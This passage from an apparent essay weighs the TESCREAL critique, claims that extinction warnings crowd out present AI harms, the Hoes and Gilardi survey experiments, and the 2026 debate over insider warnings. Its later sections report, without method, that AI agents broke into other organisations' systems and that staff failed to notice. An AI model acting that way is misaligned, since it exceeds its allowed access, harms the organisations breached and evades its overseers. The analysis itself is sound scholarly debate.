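Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) gives a more generous account, although it appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan thinks the concept is useful for showing outsiders what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, thinks that AGI built with our current understanding would wipe out humanity. Both assume that human minds are nothing special, that AI will strongly shape the future, and that our descendants can and should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would find their shared belief in elections far more striking than their quarrels. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to infer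 that anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

Much of the overlap Gebru and Torres describe is on record, which is a good answer to the charge that they invented the connections. Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and DeepMind's founders won his investment after the institute's 2010 summit. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's companies. Oddly, people who feared AGI were paying others to build it. If AGI could bring either paradise or extinction, it makes some sense to want the right people to build it first.

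Links of this kind can be misleading. For example, Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. The summary also includes the caveat that many AI researchers don't hold these views and may never have heard of them.

In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres makes the larger claim that these ideologies are the root cause of the AGI race. The documents support the narrower claim that people with these beliefs founded or funded several of the leading laboratories, which might not exist in anything like their present form without them. But companies can also have commercial reasons to join the race. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft reportedly put $10 billion into OpenAI soon afterwards. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL account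 highly polemical and said that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder, which doesn't address the criticism about the neglected history.

### Ideology as a reason to discount experts

The TESCREAL argument matters to the dispute over expertise because it gives a reason to discount warnings even from people with excellent technical credentials. If longtermists warn of extinction because their moral outlook makes it the supreme concern, listeners should treat them as advocates, not neutral experts. Gebru calls the outlook a secular religion. She thinks it appeals to billionaires because it gives them the task of saving humanity without requiring them to give up their fortunes or stop exploiting their workers.

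How much a speaker's motives should count against a claim depends on whether the claim is an estimate or an argument. Some leading figures put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16–20% or more. Nobody can check a number like that directly, so the listener has to rely on the speaker's judgment, and motives matter. If the speaker would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, hearing it should neither raise nor lower the listener's own estimate. Motives matter less for an argument, because other people can examine its steps. For example, who paid Bostrom's salary has no bearing on whether most goals would give a powerful machine a reason to acquire resources.

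Ideology also explains too little to support the argument. Torres describes two schools within the bundle, accelerationists and "doomers", who share much the same vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. If people with the same ideology can put that probability near zero or near one, something else must explain their disagreement, which is the one policymakers want experts to resolve.

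Brennan concludes that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts and has little to do with philosophy. That goes too far, because values affect how much risk people will accept, and for what. Someone who thinks AGI is the only route to a universe of 10⁵⁸ digital people, a figure Bostrom has used, may want it built despite some danger to everyone now alive, though the size of that possible future is also a reason to wait until the danger is smaller. The ideology is more relevant to whether anyone should build AGI than to how dangerous it would be.

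Hinton and Bengio are difficult to fit into the argument. Gebru said in 2023 that neither had originally belonged to the TESCREAL bundle. She suggested that Bengio had changed his mind after talking to Tegmark, and linked Hinton's change to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Torres remembered longtermists struggling for years to persuade either man. Even if these accounts are accurate, the arguments that persuaded the two men could have been good ones.

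### The language of "safety"

Gebru and Torres also object to how companies use the word "safety". They argue that a company that treats AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organisation, raise money to build the technology it warns about, and distract people from what its products already do. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* describes this as using the language of safety and of "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. One of its examples is Time magazine's report that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.

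In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru noted that OpenAI asked the US Congress for regulation, then said it might have to leave the EU when the EU moved to regulate AI. This is better evidence than a company's choice of words because it compares what the company asked for in general with how it responded to a particular law. If the charge is correct, companies should welcome rules about hypothetical systems and resist rules about the products they sell now, and anyone can check that against their lobbying. The charge is much less convincing against x-risk researchers in general. The signatories of the pause letter asked for liability for harm caused by AI, which people trying to avoid accountability would be unlikely to request.

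### Testing a system that has no defined use

The best part of the paper is its engineering argument, which doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers test a product for a particular job under what Gebru and Torres call "standard operating conditions", but a system meant to do anything, anywhere, has no particular job or standard conditions. In 2022 Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematics problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, during which users got the model to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

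A hypothetical medical program examines retinal photographs taken with one model of camera and reports whether an adult with diabetes should see an eye specialist. Its makers test it on photographs of 10,000 such adults, and specialists judge that 1,000 of them need to be seen. The program flags 900 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 450 of the other 9,000, so it misses 10% of the people who need help, and a third of its 1,350 warnings are false alarms. A hospital can decide whether that is good enough. It can also calculate the figures separately for different groups of patients, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for faces, and forbid staff to use the program on children or with another camera until someone has tested those uses.

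Now suppose that the same patients turn to a general chatbot. One asks whether blurred vision is urgent. Another uploads a picture of a sore foot, and a third asks in Amharic how much insulin to take after missing a meal, then wants help with a letter to her landlord. Nobody can list every question patients might ask, so evaluators can't draw a fair sample, and many of the questions have no single right answer. The developer may report that the chatbot scores 95% on a medical exam, but the share of patients who get good advice may be different, because patients don't ask exam questions and often leave out the symptom that matters. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, similarly argues that a model that tops the leaderboards may still fail once a developer has combined it with specialised data, safeguards and longer conversations.

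This shows that nobody can certify a chatbot for every use, but people can test it for a particular one. If a hospital only wants summaries of discharge letters in English, it can have doctors check a sample and count the errors. Testers can also search for specific dangers, such as help with making weapons, though finding none is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. Similarly, nobody certifies a person as safe in general, but we license people to fly aircraft or practise medicine. But companies release chatbots for all purposes at once, before anyone has done most of these tests. Today's models are far more capable than Galactica, but users still can't tell from a lower overall error rate where the remaining errors are.

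Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, such as detecting a crop disease or translating a particular language. They worry that the promise of AGI is drawing funding away from such projects. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, even though the big models did badly in those languages.

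Existential-risk researchers have little reason to reject any of this, because much of what they fear is a powerful system that nobody can test for the situations it will encounter.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) also opposed AGI as a goal. They cited Gebru and Torres on testing but did not base their case on the history of eugenics. Their sixteen-member team included Mitchell and Dori-Hacohen, who had both criticised the pause letter. They argue that the shared word "AGI" hides disagreement about what researchers are trying to build. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but according to one report, its agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could easily meet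 only one of these definitions.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that vague goals make for poor experiments, since almost any result can count as progress, and that definitions that look purely technical contain hidden choices about what is valuable. They add that a goal can become popular through incentives and luck without much scientific or social merit, and that experts from other fields and the people a technology affects get little say. Their most useful idea is "generality debt". Developers who appeal to a tool's flexibility can put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed work becomes harder later, as with the shortcuts that programmers call technical debt. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones.

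They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They concede that they can't rule this out, but think the word carries too much hype and that one unifying goal would still crowd out variety. Their advice about how to run a research field is sensible, and it avoids the weakest parts of the TESCREAL paper. But it has little bearing on extinction, because whether a system can escape human control doesn't depend on whether people agree to call it AGI.

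### Torres's change of view

Torres spent years in the longtermist community and in 2017 published *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, an introduction to the study of existential risk. In the Truthdig conversation, they gave three reasons for leaving the community. First, they began to read scholars who weren't white men, and longtermism's vision of the future came to look impoverished. Second, they studied population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with the value of creating people, and found longtermism's arguments weaker than they had hoped. Third, they read about utopian movements that turned violent and worried about what people might do if they thought paradise justified any means.

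None of these reasons concerns how AI works or whether it could kill everyone, and Torres didn't stop worrying about extinction. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that technology is "far more likely to cause our extinction" than to save us from the death of the Sun, and reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes, so Brennan asks how governments would enforce a moratorium without some threat of force.

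Torres's position is therefore quite different from Bender's. Bender thinks the companies' claims about the power of their systems are unfounded. In the later reference entry, Torres wants to stop a "rush to build machines far more 'intelligent' than all of humanity combined", which would not be urgent if such machines were impossible. Gebru told the Truthdig audience not to believe the hype about superintelligence. All three reject the authority of x-risk researchers, but they disagree about how dangerous the technology could become.

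## Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms? Experiments and the dispute of 2026

The crowding-out claim is that extinction warnings take attention, money or policy influence away from present harms and the people who study them. Its truth doesn't depend on whether x-risk researchers are disinterested or right about the danger. It combines three claims, about public concern, funding and influence on governments, and each compares the actual world with one in which nobody gave the warnings. Showing that x-risk researchers get a lot of attention or money therefore doesn't establish crowding out unless present harms or the people who study them would have received more without the warnings.

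### Whittaker and the Bletchley summit

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, gave one of the clearest versions of the claim in May 2023, just after Hinton left Google. She had organised Google employees against a Pentagon contract for drone software, and left the company in 2019. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she argued that talk of a machine takeover distracts people from the real and harder problem that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves. She also said that the earliest and most concrete warnings about AI had come mostly from women, particularly Black women and women of colour, and that people had found them easy to ignore until a famous man gave a different warning.

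Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes another interview, in which Whittaker said that the focus on extinction implies that a threat matters only once it reaches the most privileged people in the world. This is a reasonable suspicion about how newspapers choose their stories, but a weaker argument against working to prevent extinction. Extinction would kill low-wage workers too, and people can worry about a risk to everyone without thinking that a risk to some is trivial.

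Whittaker also told the news outlet Context that the technology industry might have too much influence over AI regulation. Many campaigners saw Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, as an example. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) describes an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, from more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the main British and American trade union federations. The signatories objected to a "closed door event" overly focused on remote risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wanted the summit to deal with harms such as being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by a lender because of one's postcode.

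The guest list supports part of the complaint. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations, half of them headquartered in the United States. Three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. But the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, all of which work on present harms. AI Now also signed the letter against the summit. The letter called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited", which is consistent with these groups having places there.

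A summit has limited seats and hours, so this is probably one of the best examples of crowding out. Even here, it is unclear whether concern about extinction displaced attention to present harms. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. If nobody had been worried about extinction, Sunak might have given the time to the unions, or he might not have held a summit.

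### An experiment on public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public attention in three survey experiments with 10,800 people from an online panel. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

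In each survey, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about existential risks from AI, a second read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated statements about different outcomes of AI. Hoes and Gilardi measured "capability" (how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it), "likelihood" (whether it would happen within ten years) and "impact" (how significant it would be if it did). They added the likelihood and impact questions after the first survey, because they realised that the capability question might be mixing the two.

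The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Survey | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
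| Existential risks: capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
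| Immediate risks: impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction stories distracted people, the changes for immediate risks should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. The seventh, perceived impact, fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That fall would be worrying if it held up, but the larger third survey did not reproduce it. Participants in that survey also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

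These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they can't settle much more. Survey respondents can rate both kinds of risk 10 out of 10, whereas editors, foundations and parliaments have to divide limited space, money and time. The surveys also asked people to rank the risks, which does force a choice, but the main test used the ratings. Participants read only five headlines in one sitting, which is weak evidence about the effect of several years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, similarly concludes that the result counts against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

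### Money and legislation

The evidence here is much thinner. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the crowding-out argument premise by premise. As they reconstruct it, talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so sceptical readers have reason to check the paper's examples.

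Their reasoning about investment is persuasive. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion while extinction warnings became far more prominent, and ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both.

Research grants are a different matter, since charities pay for most of the work that the two camps might compete over. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to efforts focused on present harms, and DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League both received major grants that year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, guesses in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people who warn of extinction have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars, but he gives no source. Even if he is right, a gap between the two totals could mean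 only that one side has richer donors. It would be better evidence if a foundation had moved its AI money from one field to the other, and none of these figures shows that.

Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. These examples rule out the strongest version of the claim, that extinction warnings stopped politicians from acting on anything else. They don't show how much more politicians would have done without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might look like a waste of effort to someone who mainly fears losing control of the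 system.

The critics have the better case on access to politicians. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that called for less talk of doomsday, notes that existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. Hanna and Bender complained in 2023 that the AI executives who met Biden that summer made "toothless" voluntary commitments that hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of real ones. These examples show who had access, but they don't show that x-risk researchers kept everyone else out, because the heads of the largest AI companies would probably have been invited to the White House anyway.

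### The argument of *The AI Con*

Bender and Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* offers a reason why warnings might help the companies even when they sound like criticism. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes the book's central passage, which describes "doomers", who expect AI to bring catastrophe, and "boosters", who expect it to bring prosperity, as "two sides of the same coin". Both believe that AI's development is inevitable, that it will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well if people handle it well. A politician who accepts all this will ask who should build AI and how fast, and is less likely to ask whether a welfare office or a school should use it.

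Gebru drew a similar conclusion in a podcast interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She thinks the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

This is a fair description of executives who warn about AGI while trying to build it, but it fits other people badly. The signatories of the pause letter asked laboratories to stop, which would have been pointless if they thought the technology inevitable. The "if" in the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise implies that building it is avoidable. These people share the boosters' belief that AI will be powerful, but two groups can agree on something because it is true, and the capability results of 2026 have made that belief much harder to dismiss. *The AI Con* also says that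 the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or even nonexistent, a claim that was easier to defend in 2025 than in 2026.

### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives", and added that this was "not a marketing stunt".

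Evan Hubinger, who did not resign and leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), backed him publicly. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

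Gebru answered that the companies were engaged in regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Her interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), came out two days after President Trump and several AI executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards. She said that technology leaders were marketing faulty, unreliable systems as "all-knowing" and "superintelligent", and lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. The voluntary standards fit this account well, as does the UN Security Council meeting a week earlier, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who briefed ambassadors on the risks of AI. But an x-risk researcher could agree with all of it, because letting the companies police themselves is even worse if the danger is real.

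Her account of their motives is harder to test. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been amplifying the rhetoric to help with share offerings and defence contracts, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to go public. If the same motive explains both selling shares and not selling them, it is difficult to say what would count against it. She also recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI more than climate change. He replied that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could. Musk, at least, was therefore warning about extinction long before there were any share offerings to promote.

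Bender and colleagues published a reading list for people frightened by the warnings. They put "whistleblower" in quotation marks, apparently referring to Coxon, and said that policymakers who should know better were falling for Big Tech's narrative. But they also wrote that a subculture in the industry "fervently believes" it is building a machine god, so they don't seem to think that everyone giving these warnings is lying.

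Other critics returned to the crowding-out claim. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The September warnings did give critics like her an audience, since editors wanted a response. But Gebru complained to Duran that she was having to tell journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist", which takes time away from her own research. Surveys of public concern would not detect that lost research time, which may be the most convincing example of crowding out in the dispute.

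### What an insider can testify to

Marcus gave the most useful answer to Coxon because he separated what Coxon could know from what he couldn't. Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, so he could report what people there think. Marcus defended him against false stories about his career and noted that Hubinger had corroborated him. But Marcus saw less reason to think that people at AI companies understand the world outside their technical field. A prediction that machines will exterminate humanity is implicitly a prediction about a war, and Marcus says he has never seen anyone in that field explain with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine would get from wanting to win to killing everyone.

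This is a good objection to the word "all". It has less force against Christiano, who warned of losing control, which could be permanent and terrible without killing everyone. Marcus's expertise has limits too. He is no more a specialist in war than Coxon is. He also claims that a decade of extinction talk has, on net, made the companies richer. That is a causal claim about investors, and he has no more evidence for it than Swoboda and colleagues found.

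The science writer Philip Ball goes further. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but its summary says that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to the recent break-in by OpenAI's agents, which anyone could have read about in the news. Ball says that Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air". His longer essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, and that they have come to believe it themselves. He quotes Bender's complaint about how the news coverage was constructing expertise.

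Ball is right that Hubinger's number deserves little weight without an account of how he reached it. Ball's general rule is less convincing. Companies that sell dangerous products have usually played down the danger, as Swoboda and colleagues note of tobacco and energy, so a warning from inside the industry goes against the usual bias. Ball is concerned with a different bias, the tendency to overrate the importance of one's own work, which could lead AI researchers to exaggerate both the promise and the danger. That is a reason to discount what they say about how powerful their systems will become, but not to trust them less than people who have never worked on the systems.

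### Futrelle's case for regulation

On 14 September, the day Lennard's article and Ball's first one appeared, the left-wing American magazine The Nation published the opposite view. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches in a kitchen, where seeing one usually means there are many more. He cites Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the OpenAI incident. She wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and she wasn't sure there would be another warning as clear. Futrelle concludes that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively.

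Cotra's percentage describes a feeling, and nobody knows how far a break-in is from a takeover. But the incidents are things that real systems did, so they are a different kind of evidence from Bostrom's thought experiments. Ball replies, following the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that OpenAI had poor security and that its staff could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. With that condition he concedes a great deal, because x-risk researchers have never assumed that companies will be careful, and a large part of what they fear is a company that doesn't notice what its agents are doing.

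Futrelle's article also shows that someone can hold views from both camps. He believes the extinction warnings but still distrusts the companies. He wants binding rules, whereas Gebru fears that extinction talk will help the companies escape them. Either position could lead someone to support liability for what AI agents do.

### Does the sales-pitch explanation fit people who resign?

Coxon's warning doesn't look like a sales pitch, since he gave up his job and publicly accused two employers of recklessness. According to Futrelle, two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, then echoed the warnings and announced that they were leaving to join the testing non-profit METR. The simplest explanation is that they all mean what they say, which Marcus and Ball both accept. People who resign can have other motives, such as fame, and some former employees may still own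 shares, but even sincere forecasts can be wrong.

The advertising explanation works better for executives, but Coxon's testimony raises a problem for it even there. He said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press to sound sensible, but express fear to him in private. If the warnings were mainly advertising, they should be stronger in public than in private. This is one man's account, but it concerns what his colleagues say, which is the kind of thing Marcus thinks Coxon is qualified to report.

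One version of the idea is unaffected by all this because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy specialist at University College London, who has pointed out that claims about existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". A company can profit from a sincere warning as easily as from a cynical one if investors hear that its product is powerful and lawmakers forget about fraud and deepfakes. Coxon's reasons for resigning don't show whether investors and lawmakers react this way.
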